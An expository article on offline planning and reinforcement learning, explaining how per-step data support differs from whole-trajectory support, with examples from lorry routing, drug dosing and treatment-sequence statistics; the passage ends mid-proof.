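# Per-step support and whole-trajectory support in multi-step plans

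## Plans, learned models and recorded data

Planning, in robotics and artificial intelligence, means using a model of the surroundings to predict where candidate sequences of actions would lead, and choosing one whose predicted outcome is good. A chess program's model is the rules of chess. Nobody can write down comparable rules for a robot arm that handles soft objects, so engineers train a model, usually a neural network, on recordings of what happened when people or earlier control programs acted. The network tends to predict well in situations that resemble the recordings but can be badly wrong elsewhere. Many planning methods therefore search only the states and actions that the recordings cover, which researchers call the support of the data.

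Such methods often test a plan one step at a time. But every step in a plan can be familiar even if nobody ever carried out the whole sequence. A plan like that has per-step support without whole-trajectory support.

### States, actions and trajectories

Multi-step decision problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. At time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$. An agent (whatever makes the choices) takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. This move is called a transition. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the agent tries to collect a large total reward. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H)$, and a plan is a trajectory proposed before it is carried out.

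Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of a trajectory as a product over its steps. Without the rewards it reads

$$p(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The transition terms look only at the present state, which is legitimate if that state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. A state with this property is a Markov state. A single photograph of a moving ball lacks it, because the photograph shows position and leaves out velocity. As Murphy points out, widening the state can always restore the property, in the extreme by putting the entire history into it. The wider the state, though, the more rarely the same one turns up twice in a dataset.

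For example, suppose half of the lorries in a haulage firm's log drive from depot A to junction J and on to B, and the other half drive from C to J and on to D. The state is the lorry's location, and the action is the road it takes from there. The logging policy is the rule, or mixture of rules, that chose the recorded actions. Here it is a mixture of two rules, one for each route.

Theorists commonly treat a dataset as $n$ trajectories drawn independently from the distribution that the logging policy produces, as *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does. Coverage then comes down to occupancy, which is how often a policy visits a given state-action pair at a given step:

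$$d_t^{\mu}(s,a)=\Pr\nolimits_{\mu}[\,s_t=s,\;a_t=a\,].$$

*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the same quantity for the state alone, $d_t^{\mu}(s)$. In the haulage log, every lorry is at J after one leg, so J has occupancy 1 at that step, and the pair "at J, take the road to D" has occupancy 1/2. An agent that can still act can raise the occupancy of poorly covered states by visiting them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a planner with a fixed log must rely on whatever support the logged data provide.

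### Searching a learned model

The basic method is to fit a model to the data, then use it to search for a sequence of actions with a high predicted score. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as workable for relatively well-behaved systems whose data cover the states and actions sufficiently, and warns that model errors are especially damaging when the model is used for optimisation.

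The reason is easiest to see in the cross-entropy method, a common search method. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that use this method with world models, which are learned models of how an environment responds to actions. The planner samples 300 action sequences, uses the model to predict the result of each, and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. It then draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Some sequences get a low prediction because they really are good, and others only because the model is wrong about them. The planner sees nothing but the prediction, so it can end up choosing a bad plan that the model wrongly rates as cheap. Researchers call this model exploitation.

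David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a well-known case in *World Models* (2018). They modelled a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. A controller trained inside the model learned to move in a way that, in some runs, kept the modelled monsters from firing at all. The gap between scores in the model and in the real game depended on how much randomness the model's predictions contained. With almost no randomness, the modelled monsters did not fire whatever the controller did. Controllers trained there averaged 2,086 steps in the model and 193 in the real game, a little worse than the 210 of random play. With much more randomness, the model was harder than the game, and controllers averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

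Recent models have the same weakness. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a model of a robot arm in which a cube attaches to the arm even when the grasp misses it. Better search can't fix this error, because it only finds the false grasp sooner. Tian and colleagues measured the effect of searching longer by executing the planner's current plan after every round. In a task that requires steering through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%, so exploitation is common but not universal.

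*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the idea into a definition. Let $J_P(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when transitions follow $P$. The true transitions $P$ and the learned ones $\hat P$ are exploitable if there are two policies with

$$J_P(\pi)>J_P(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat P}(\pi')>J_{\hat P}(\pi),$$

so that reality favours one policy and the model favours the other. The paper proves that such a pair nearly always exists. It is enough that the set of available policies contains an open subset, which means roughly that every action probability can vary a little in any direction. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies identically and cases in which one of the two models values every policy the same.

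An inversion may be too small to care about, and the theorem gives no assurance that a search will find it. The paper therefore also works out when large inversions are impossible. Take rewards between 0 and 1, and weight a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so that about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps count. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the true and the learned next-state distributions at any state-action pair; it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. The two models cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides as long as

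$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, the maximum reward for a single step, an error of $\delta=0.01$ allows a horizon of 11 steps, while a horizon of 101 steps needs $\delta=0.0001$. $\delta$ is the worst-case error over all states and actions, including those absent from the data, where nothing in training limits the error. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the permitted horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$, hardly more than one step. This makes it appealing to keep the planner to states and actions that the data cover.

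### Safety arguments inside the model

The same difficulty affects claims that a plan is safe. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, plans the movements of a simulated robot among hazards, using only a fixed dataset. One learned network predicts the next state $z_{k+1}$. Another estimates the distance to the nearest violation, from which the planner subtracts a buffer to get a safety margin $h$. Every step of the plan must satisfy

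$$h(z_{k+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(z_k),\qquad \alpha=0.05,$$

so the margin can shrink by at most a twentieth per step. The solver can certify that a plan meets this condition at every step to within a small tolerance. Yet both sides of the inequality are outputs of networks, and Younger states plainly that the planner enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment. The robot carries out only the first action and then plans afresh from a new observation. That limits how long one mistaken prediction can go uncorrected, though it does little for a robot whose first action is already the fatal one.

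Showing that a plan is safe in a model establishes that it is safe in reality only if the model is accurate along the course the plan would take. Classical methods of safe control assume this accuracy by treating the dynamics as known. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) test a case where the assumption fails. They trained a model of a simple car on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves one and a half times as fast. Existing safety filters, programs that override an action when its predicted future looks dangerous, let the car hit an obstacle because they had learned their safety values from the model's inaccurate dynamics.

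### What "near the data" means

In the loosest sense, a state-action pair is near the data if the logging policy could have produced it, meaning $P_{\mathcal D}(s,a)>0$, where $P_{\mathcal D}$ is the distribution that generated the dataset. This is the mathematical definition of support, and it is convenient in proofs. It is a weak practical test because if the recorded operator's actions carry a little Gaussian noise, every action has positive density, including actions too unlikely to appear in any realistic dataset.

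Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, instead count a pair as in-distribution when $P_{\mathcal D}(s,a)\ge c$ for some chosen minimum $c>0$. They train a second model to estimate the density because its exact value is unknown. They also acknowledge that passing this test does not guarantee an accurate prediction. In the two-room task above, for example, Tian and colleagues traced many failures to the training data, in which the stored positions moved half as far per action as the images showed, and the model learned this error. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%, while the same fine-tuning on the original positions hardly helped.

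Distance to actual recordings is the remaining sense. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, draw a ball of radius $r$ around each of the training points they keep and trust the model inside the union of the balls. A pair $(s,a)$ passes if

$$\min_i\|(s,a)-(s_i,a_i)\|<r.$$

Closeness to the training data bounds the model's error if we also assume that the error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If every point in the trusted region lies within $b$ of a training point, and the largest error at the training points is $e$, then the error anywhere in the region is at most $Lb+e$. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, $L$ is about 0.19, $b$ about 0.36 and $e$ about 0.12, which gives a bound of about 0.19. The main weakness is that $L$ can only be estimated from samples, so the bound holds only with a stated probability. The method also assumes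 deterministic dynamics.

The density test and the distance test can disagree. Pairs near a single outlier count as close to the data even though the density there is tiny. In a small dataset, a pair in a high-density region can happen to lie far from every sample.

### Four grades of support

Any of these tests can apply to a larger or smaller piece of a plan. Suppose we use the density version, where $\mu$ is the logging policy and $p_\mu$ is the distribution of recorded trajectories, and the haulage firm now wants to send a lorry from A through J to D.

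| Grade | Condition | Lowest value for A–J–D |
|---|---|---|
| State support | $d_t^{\mu}(s_t)\ge c_{\text{state}}$ at every step | 1/2 |
| Per-step support | $d_t^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\ge c_{\text{step}}$ at every step | 1/2 |
| Window support | $d_t^{\mu}(s_t,a_t,\dots,s_{t+k-1},a_{t+k-1})\ge c_{\text{window}}$ for every run of $k$ steps | 0 (for $k=2$) |
| Whole-trajectory support | $p_\mu(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_H)\ge c_{\text{whole}}$ | 0 |

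In the window condition, $d_t^{\mu}$ is the probability that the logging policy produces the entire run starting at step $t$. Many methods ignore the step number and check only whether the state, state-action pair or run appears anywhere in the data. With discrete states and actions, a sequence is never more probable than any of its parts, so whole-trajectory support at a given threshold implies the other grades of support at that threshold. In practice, though, the grades need different thresholds. If lorries chose evenly between two roads at ten junctions in a row, each choice would have occupancy 1/2, but each complete route would have probability 1/1,024. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) accordingly treats state-action coverage and trajectory coverage as separate conditions.

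A two-step window covers every choice on a two-leg route. But if there is a second junction K just beyond J, so that all lorries pass J and then K, a two-step window no longer reveals the gap. The log contains both A–J–K and J–K–D, even though it does not contain A–J–K–D.

State support is also weak because it ignores how one state leads to the next. A plan in which a lorry at J takes the road to B and arrives at D visits only familiar places, and even the pair "at J, take the road to B" is familiar, but the transition is impossible. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that a learned model predicted this kind of transition. Its training data showed a car avoiding two forbidden areas and never entering one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the next predicted image showed the car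 safely somewhere else. The predicted state looked normal, so a check on predicted states alone would have overstated the prediction's reliability. They therefore measure the model's uncertainty about the transition from a given state under a given action.

Tian and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, 95% of the plans that had turned bad had predicted end states as close to the training data as real images are. Restricting every action to the recorded range did not help either, since 16% of the problems solved along the way were lost with or without the restriction. These tests cover the state and the action separately. A familiar state and an ordinary action can still make an unrecorded pair, so the results do not show that plans with proper per-step support fail.

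The route A–J–D has no such fault. The log shows lorries driving from A to J and from J to D, so both transitions are possible, but it contains no trip along the whole route. The dispatcher may never have had a load at A for a customer in D. Or the log may omit something, such as a lorry's weight, that determines which roads out of J it can take. If there is good reason to trust each leg, is there also good reason to trust the whole route?

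## When support at every step carries over to the whole plan

If each leg of a route appears in the log, the log could have contained the whole route, provided two conditions hold. Nothing except the lorry's location and the road chosen must affect what happens next, and whoever chose the recorded roads must have based each choice on the location alone. Real logs often violate both conditions. If only the second fails, the full route may never appear in the log, however long the log grows, but its outcome may still be easy to predict. It is more serious if the first fails, because every leg can then be safe in the log while the whole route ends in an accident.

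### Multiplying the steps

A logging policy $\mu$ is memoryless if its choice of action depends only on the current state and possibly the step number. If the state is Markov and the logging policy is memoryless, the probability $p_\mu(\tau)$ of recording a trajectory $\tau$ is, as before, the product of the starting state's probability and, for every step, the action probability $\mu_t(a_t\mid s_t)$ and the transition probability.

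When states and actions are discrete, a whole plan has positive probability if it has per-step support, meaning every state-action pair in it has positive occupancy, and every transition is possible. Occupancy is the product $d_t^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)=d_t^{\mu}(s_t)\,\mu_t(a_t\mid s_t)$, so if it is positive, the action probability must be positive too. The starting state also has positive probability because the first pair has positive occupancy. Since every transition is possible, all the factors in $p_\mu(\tau)$ are positive, and so is their product.

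If we drop both assumptions, the probability is still a product, but each factor depends on the entire history $h_t=(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t)$:

$$p_\mu(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\mu(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

A pair's count in a dataset adds up its occurrences across all the histories that lead to it, so the count can be large even if the pair never occurs after the plan's own history.

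### Almost every long plan is new

A positive probability may still be tiny. Suppose a process has 30 steps, each with one possible state and two possible actions. It has 60 state-action pairs and $2^{30}$ trajectories, about 1.07 billion. If the logging policy chooses each action by a fair coin toss, each pair occurs about 5,000 times in 10,000 recorded runs. But those runs contain at most 10,000 different trajectories, less than 0.001% of the total, so nearly any plan a planner might propose is missing from the data.

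A test on the probability of whole trajectories cannot distinguish between them here, because every trajectory has the same probability, roughly $9\times10^{-10}$. A test that requires only a positive probability accepts them all, and one with a threshold above $9\times10^{-10}$ rejects them all, including the 10,000 that happened. But window support is achievable for windows of ten consecutive choices, because each possible run of that length occurs about ten times at any given place in the sequence.

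A new plan's outcome can still be easy to predict. Suppose each choice earns a reward of 0 or 1, with a probability that depends only on the step and the choice. We can then estimate a plan's expected total reward by adding 30 averages, each based on about 5,000 observations. Each average has a standard error of at most 0.007, and their sum has a standard error of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 30. This is accurate enough for almost any purpose, and it holds for all billion plans.

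A planner would pick the plan with the highest predicted total, not a random one, and chance errors in the data tend to overstate that plan's rewards. In this example the overstatement is small. It is greatest when the two choices are equally good at every step, and even then it averages only about 0.12 over the whole plan.

The prediction is so easy because we assume that earlier choices don't affect later rewards. Without that assumption, it would matter that the 5,000 observations of a pair might all come from histories unlike the plan's.

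### Logs made by more than one rule

In the haulage log, half of the lorries drive A–J–B and the other half C–J–D. A step-by-step estimate for the new route A–J–D multiplies the share of lorries that start at A ($1/2$), the share of those that go to J ($1$), and the share of all lorries at J that take the road to D ($1/2$). This gives the route a probability of $0.25$, although its actual frequency is $0$.

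| Route | Share of the log | Step-by-step estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A–J–B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A–J–D | 0 | 0.25 |
| C–J–B | 0 | 0.25 |
| C–J–D | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Each of the two rules behind the log is memoryless, but their mixture is not, because a lorry's road out of J depends on which rule was in force when it set out, and that rule can be identified from its starting point. The same happens whenever several people or programs contribute runs to one dataset. It also happens when a program collects data while it is still learning. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, treat such a dataset as the output of a single policy that draws one version of the program at random at the start of each run.

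Their main theorem explains why state-action counts can't reveal the problem. Whatever the logging policy remembers, there is a memoryless policy with exactly the same occupancy, under a mild condition that always holds if later steps count for less by a constant factor. To construct it, take the share of visits to each state in which the logging policy chose each action:

$$\tilde\mu(a\mid s)=\frac{d^{\mu}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s)}.$$

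Here $d^\mu$ adds up visits over all steps. The two policies have the same expected total reward but can produce different trajectories. The paper's smallest example has one state and two actions, "repeat" and "end". The logging policy repeats exactly $n$ times before ending, so every recorded run has $n+1$ steps. The memoryless counterpart ends with a fixed probability at each step, so it produces runs of every length. A support check that ignores the step number would also accept a plan to end immediately, because the logs contain "end" in the only state. Adding the step number to the state would fix this.

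Laroche and colleagues also prove that every trajectory the original policy can produce has positive probability under the memoryless one. The converse is false, as the route A–J–D shows. A per-step check that requires only positive occupancy therefore never rejects a trajectory that the logging policy could have produced, but it may accept some that the policy could not.

Whether those extra acceptances do harm depends on the transitions. The planner chooses its own actions, so it needs only $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, not the logging policy's action probabilities. If location really is a Markov state, the outcome of driving from J to D doesn't depend on whether the lorry came from A or C, so the planner can predict it from the logged trips that came from C. Route A–J–D then has a predictable outcome even though it has zero probability under the logging policy.

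A mixture can cause errors even with a Markov state if the log omits the results of single steps. Suppose the firm records only the total duration of each trip, and a model estimates the time for each leg from these totals. The model might overestimate A–J and J–D by an hour each and underestimate J–B and C–J by an hour each. It would then predict the recorded routes, A–J–B and C–J–D, perfectly but overestimate A–J–D by two hours. If the drivers had chosen their roads at J regardless of where they came from, the log would contain all four routes, and the errors would be immediately visible.

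This is the idea behind a general result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* for Markov states and memoryless policies. Suppose a learned reward function predicts the total rewards of recorded trajectories with a small mean squared error. On the trajectories of a different policy, the error can grow by a factor of about $H^3$ times the state-action concentrability, which is the largest ratio of how often the new policy produces a state-action pair at a given step to how often the logging policy does. The bound doesn't require a similar ratio for whole trajectories. Errors in the first and second halves of a trajectory might cancel, but at any state that appears often in the log, the same first half continues into many different second halves, and the errors can't cancel in all of them.

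### What the state leaves out

Now suppose that the lorries based at A are tall, those based at C are low, and the road from J to D passes under a low bridge. The log is the same as before, with every lorry arriving safely and many safe trips on each leg of A–J–D, but the first lorry to drive the whole route will hit the bridge.

Location is no longer a Markov state, because height also affects what happens next. What a model learns about the road to D is an average over the heights $u$ of the lorries that took it:

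$$\hat P(\text{arrives}\mid J,\text{road to D})=\sum_u \Pr\nolimits_\mu(u\mid J,\text{road to D})\,\Pr(\text{arrives}\mid u,\text{road to D}).$$

In the log, only low lorries took that road, so the estimate is 1, but the correct value for a tall lorry is 0. The weights in the average come from the logging policy, so the learned transition probability reflects the firm's past choices as much as the road itself. More data of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty of the estimate without correcting it.

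Recording height catches the error without sending a lorry, because the pair "tall lorry at J, take the road to D" then has an occupancy of zero and an ordinary per-step check rejects the plan. Checking three consecutive stops at a time also catches it, even if nobody has thought of height, because no lorry in the log went from A to J and then to D. But this second test rejects the plan even when there is no bridge and the route is safe. It also works only if the window stretches back to a stop that distinguishes tall lorries from low ones, so three stops are too few when the second junction K is in between.

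Since the log is the same with and without the bridge, the dispatcher cannot work out from it which case applies. Someone has to know the height of the bridge or find out by other means. The reason the route is missing also matters. Perhaps no customer ever wanted that delivery, or perhaps earlier dispatchers knew about the bridge, in which case the gap in the log is evidence that the route is unsafe.

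Effects that build up over time cause the same kind of failure. Suppose the body clears a fifth of a drug each day. In the hospital's records, patients receive 10 mg a day for at most three days in a row, then none for several weeks, and the recorded state is the patient's symptoms. After three doses the body holds 24.4 mg. A planner proposes a dose every day for ten days, which would bring the level to 44.6 mg. If harm sets in suddenly at 40 mg, with no earlier symptoms, the eighth dose causes it. Yet each of those eight doses is given to a patient without symptoms, which is common in the records. Checking three days at a time would also accept the plan, because three doses in a row are common too. Checking four days at a time would reject it, because no patient in the records received four doses in a row.

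The hospital could fix the state without measuring the drug level, since the dates of earlier doses determine it. The state needs only a running total that falls by a fifth each day and rises by 10 mg with every dose. The plan would then reach the pair "33 mg in the body, give 10 mg", which the records do not contain.

### Treating the whole history as the state

When we don't know which part of a run's history matters, the safest choice is to keep all of it, even though two runs rarely share a long history.

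Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*, work out what this costs in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from a fixed dataset. They analyse a cautious method that marks down the estimated value of anything the data cover thinly. With $N$ recorded steps and $|\mathcal H|$ possible histories, the learned policy falls short of the best one by an amount that they bound, up to logarithmic factors, by

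$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,|\mathcal H|\,H^3}{N}}+\frac{C\,|\mathcal H|\,H^2}{N},$$

where $C$ is again a concentrability, this time for pairs of a history and an action. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps $H$, so the data needed for a useful guarantee grow exponentially too. As they point out, a learner that meets an unrecorded history, and has no way to generalise from others, can only act at random.

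One of their experiments resembles the lorry problem. An agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid, and its first steps decide where the goal will be. Going down from the start trips a switch that puts the goal in the lower right corner, surrounded by lava. Going right trips one that puts it in the lower left corner, where it is safe to reach. The agent can't see which switch it has tripped. A plan that first goes down and then heads for the lower left corner can consist entirely of familiar moves, but it misses the goal, which is in the lower right corner.

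The training data were 5,000 runs, half random and half from a policy that mostly headed for the dangerous goal. Imitating the best quarter of the runs produced a program that also headed for the dangerous goal. Conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method, aimed for the safe goal but often went down at the start. The authors think its network, which processed the observations in sequence, had dropped the relevant part of the history.

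Their remedy is to compress each history into a short summary. An extra term in the training objective places two histories close together if they lead to similar rewards and next observations. The bound then depends on the number of summaries instead of the much larger number of histories, with an added error term for imperfect compression. On the grid, conservative Q-learning with this addition reliably took the route to the safe goal.

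The gains elsewhere were smaller. In a three-dimensional maze, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.71, well within the spread of the results, and from 0.43 to 0.58 when the agent always started in the room farthest from the goal. In the word game Wordle, the addition made almost no difference because ordinary training had already produced summaries of the right kind. The exponential bound is a worst case, and a network can learn what to remember through ordinary training, though this isn't guaranteed.

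Merging states can also weaken coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to evaluate a policy when the learner's set of candidate value functions (predictions of future reward) is assumed only to contain the correct one. The amount of data required then depends on coverage in a coarser process that merges some of the original states. That coverage can worsen exponentially with the number of steps, even if the data cover the original states well. Recording complete trajectories instead of separate steps does not help.

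### Covering the hidden states instead

The natural measure of coverage for theorists compares how often two policies produce the same state. If the state is the whole history, this measure becomes a ratio between the probabilities of entire sequences. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that most modern methods then lose their advantage over importance sampling, an older technique that reweights complete trajectories.

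However, there may be only a few hidden states behind all these histories. The lorries, for example, have just two heights. We can therefore ask whether the data cover the hidden states well enough. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) proposes two conditions of this kind. Both use the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history so far. Belief coverage requires, roughly, that the recorded histories lead to sufficiently varied beliefs. A log with both tall and low lorries, distinguishable by where they came from, would pass. Outcome coverage requires later observations to carry information about the hidden state. A stronger form, called outcome revealing, requires them to help distinguish all the hidden states.

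These conditions are enough to evaluate a memoryless policy with a reasonable amount of data if the logging policy was also memoryless. For policies with memory, Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, found that whether they are enough depends on the evaluation method. In their example, the logging policy chooses randomly between left and right. The two policies being evaluated both go left at every step before the last. At the last step, if all earlier actions were left, one policy goes left again and earns a reward of 1, while the other goes right and earns nothing. The two policies act identically on all other histories.

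A method that queries the two policies only on recorded histories can't distinguish them until the log contains that unbroken run, which takes on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. A method that fits a model avoids this problem because it can run both policies inside the model and compare what they do. The paper proves that fitting a model needs only a moderate amount of data if belief coverage holds and one of two other conditions is met. Either each single observation must carry enough information about the hidden state, or the logging policy must be memoryless and the later observations together must carry enough information about that state.

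This is good news for planners with learned models, but another result in the paper shows that the form of the model matters a great deal. The real process has one state until the last choice, where going left leads to a good outcome and going right to a bad one. The learner considers two models that both use the complete sequence of actions as their state. One matches the real process, and the other differs only in predicting a good outcome for the sequence that goes right at every step. Data from a random logging policy cannot distinguish the two models until it includes that exact sequence.

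With 30 choices and 10,000 runs, the chance that the data include a given exceptional plan is about one in 100,000. The predictions for the billion plans in the earlier example were reliable because the model's small state ruled out such exceptions in advance, which the data alone did not do.

In 2025, one case was still open, in which the logging policy has memory and the hidden states can be detected only from later observations. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, has since settled it with a construction almost as simple as the lorry example. An agent moves along a corridor with two lanes that look the same to the learner. At each step it can continue in its lane, pass a gate that puts it in lane 0, or pass a gate that puts it in lane 1. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1.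 The learner knows everything except which lane the agent enters if it continues at the first step. The policy to be evaluated always continues, so its value depends entirely on that lane.

The logging policy picks its first action at random and then tends to repeat itself. If it has never used a gate, it continues with probability 2/3. Otherwise, it uses the same gate as last time with probability 2/3. Each other action has probability 1/6. The coverage is excellent by the usual standards, because the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time from the second step on, and no action ever has a probability below 1/6. Jajoo shows that the belief and outcome conditions also hold, with constants that do not depend on the number of steps, when the outcome condition averages over the histories leading to each hidden state.

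But a gate wipes out all trace of the first step. A run is informative only if the agent never uses one, and the probability of that is

$$\frac13\left(\frac23\right)^{H-2}.$$

At $H=24$ this is about one run in 22,000. Even when given both candidate models in full, the best possible method needs 43 runs at $H=4$ and 143,982 at $H=24$ to identify the policy's value correctly nine times out of ten.

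Jajoo also computed how many runs the learner needs if it can see the lane at the second step, with the same logging policy. Four are enough, however long the plan is, because the first "continue" occurs in a third of all runs, and each of those runs gives the answer immediately when the lane is visible. The same step-level coverage can be almost useless when the state is hidden.

The weakness shows up when the state includes the logging policy's memory. The state then records whether the policy has ever used a gate, and the occupancy of "has never used a gate" falls by a third with each step. A per-step check on this wider state, with a sensible threshold, would reject a long plan that always continues.

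Many real processes are easier to handle than this because the distant past gradually stops mattering. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, use this by treating two histories as the same if they lead to nearly the same belief. The approach requires that similar beliefs lead to similar actions and future rewards. If old observations also lose their influence quickly enough, the last $T$ steps can replace the full history. With ten possible combinations of observation and action per step, a three-step window has 1,000 possible forms, compared with $10^{30}$ for a 30-step history.

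The drug fades in this way. About 1% of a dose is left after 20 days, so a record of the last few weeks contains nearly everything that matters. A lorry's height does not fade, and neither does the lane in Jajoo's corridor while the agent continues, so for those no fixed window is long enough for every plan.

### Sequences of treatments

Medical statisticians have worked on a version of this problem for decades, because they want to know how patients would have fared under a sequence of treatments that few or none of them received. Their name for the support condition is positivity. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, state it as follows. Let $\bar L_j$ be all the measurements on a patient up to decision $j$, and $\bar A_{j-1}$ all the earlier treatments. Then for every treatment $a_j$ under consideration,

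$$\Pr(\bar L_j=\bar l_j,\bar A_{j-1}=\bar a_{j-1})>0\;\Rightarrow\;\Pr(A_j=a_j\mid\bar L_j=\bar l_j,\bar A_{j-1}=\bar a_{j-1})>0.$$

Whatever has happened to a patient so far, each treatment must still have some chance of coming next. This condition applies to single steps, but each step's probability is conditional on the whole history, so the probabilities can be multiplied without assuming a Markov state or a memoryless doctor. Every treatment sequence then has a positive probability, which is how the review *Incremental causal effects* (2021) states the requirement. The haulage log doesn't meet this condition, because a lorry that has come from A to J has zero probability of taking the road to D.

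Violations can be structural or practical. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies*, a 2023 paper, calls a violation structural if some patients could never receive the treatment, in which case even an infinite sample would not help. A practical violation arises by chance or because the dataset is small. The missing route in the haulage log is a structural violation if the firm's rules exclude it. The billion missing sequences of coin tosses are practical violations, since each would eventually appear with more tosses.

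Neither label tells us whether we can predict the outcome from the data. If location is a Markov state, we can predict the outcome of A–J–D even though the route will never appear in the log. But we can't predict the outcome of a sequence of 30 coin tosses that is missing only by chance if its effect might differ from that of every other sequence.

Chatton, Schomaker and colleagues (2024), in *Is checking for sequential positivity violations getting you down?*, looked for positivity violations in records of 2,352 children with HIV in southern Africa. With $T$ decisions, up to $2^T$ sequences of treatment and no treatment are possible. These data contained far fewer because children who started the drugs stayed on them. Over four decisions, that leaves five sequences out of 16.

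Even so, the data became sparse at later decisions. The researchers examined two rules that delay treatment until a child's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, or the share of white blood cells that are CD4 cells falls below a threshold. They searched for groups of children who were due to start treatment under a rule but almost never did. They found none at the first decision. With the higher threshold, they found two such groups at six months and 13 at nine months. With the lower threshold, they found one at six months and seven at nine months.

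One group consisted of 43 children who were fairly healthy at the outset but declined quickly enough to qualify for treatment at six months. Only one of them (2.3%) started it then. An estimate of outcomes for such children under the rule would depend almost entirely on that one child.

All the violations disappeared when the researchers pooled the data from different dates. Pooling assumes that the relationship between a child's condition and the start of treatment is the same at every date, which may or may not be true, and it added no children to the study. Wang and Tom make a similar point about models of treatment effects, which can fill gaps in the data by extrapolation. A planner that relies on a Markov state similarly assumes that what it has learned about an action after some histories also holds after others. Chatton and colleagues say that deciding whether a violation is structural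 or practical takes expert knowledge of the subject, because the data can't show which it is.

Statisticians can also avoid the gap by studying a less ambitious change. If doctors never begin a certain treatment later than some time after diagnosis, the analysis can exclude those late starts. Incremental interventions remove the need for positivity altogether. They raise or lower the probabilities of treatments that patients already receive, so a treatment with zero probability stays at zero. However, such an analysis cannot evaluate sequences outside current practice. In the haulage log, an incremental intervention would change nothing, because each lorry's starting point already determines its road out of J.

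## How small departures multiply over many steps

A new policy can stay close to the logging policy at every step and still produce whole trajectories that the logging policy would almost never produce. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, while the new policy picks the first action with probability 0.6. At each step, the first action is only 1.2 times as likely as under the logging policy. But over 100 steps, the trajectory that takes the first action every time becomes $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million, times as likely. Whether the per-step ratio or the whole-trajectory ratio matters depends on the question being asked about the new policy.

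### Two ratios

These factors are examples of the two kinds of concentrability. For a new policy $\pi$ and a logging policy $\mu$, they are

$$C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{\mu}(s,a)},\qquad C_{\text{traj}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}.$$

$C_{\text{sa}}$ is the state-action concentrability from the previous section. Trajectory concentrability, $C_{\text{traj}}$, is the same ratio for complete trajectories. $C_{\text{sa}}$ is infinite if the new policy can produce a state-action pair that the logging policy cannot, and $C_{\text{traj}}$ is infinite if the new policy can produce a trajectory that the logging policy cannot.

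$C_{\text{sa}}$ never exceeds $C_{\text{traj}}$. If $C_{\text{traj}}$ is infinite, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise $p_\pi(\tau)\le C_{\text{traj}}\,p_\mu(\tau)$ for every trajectory. The occupancy of a pair is the total probability of all the trajectories that pass through it, so adding up this inequality over those trajectories gives

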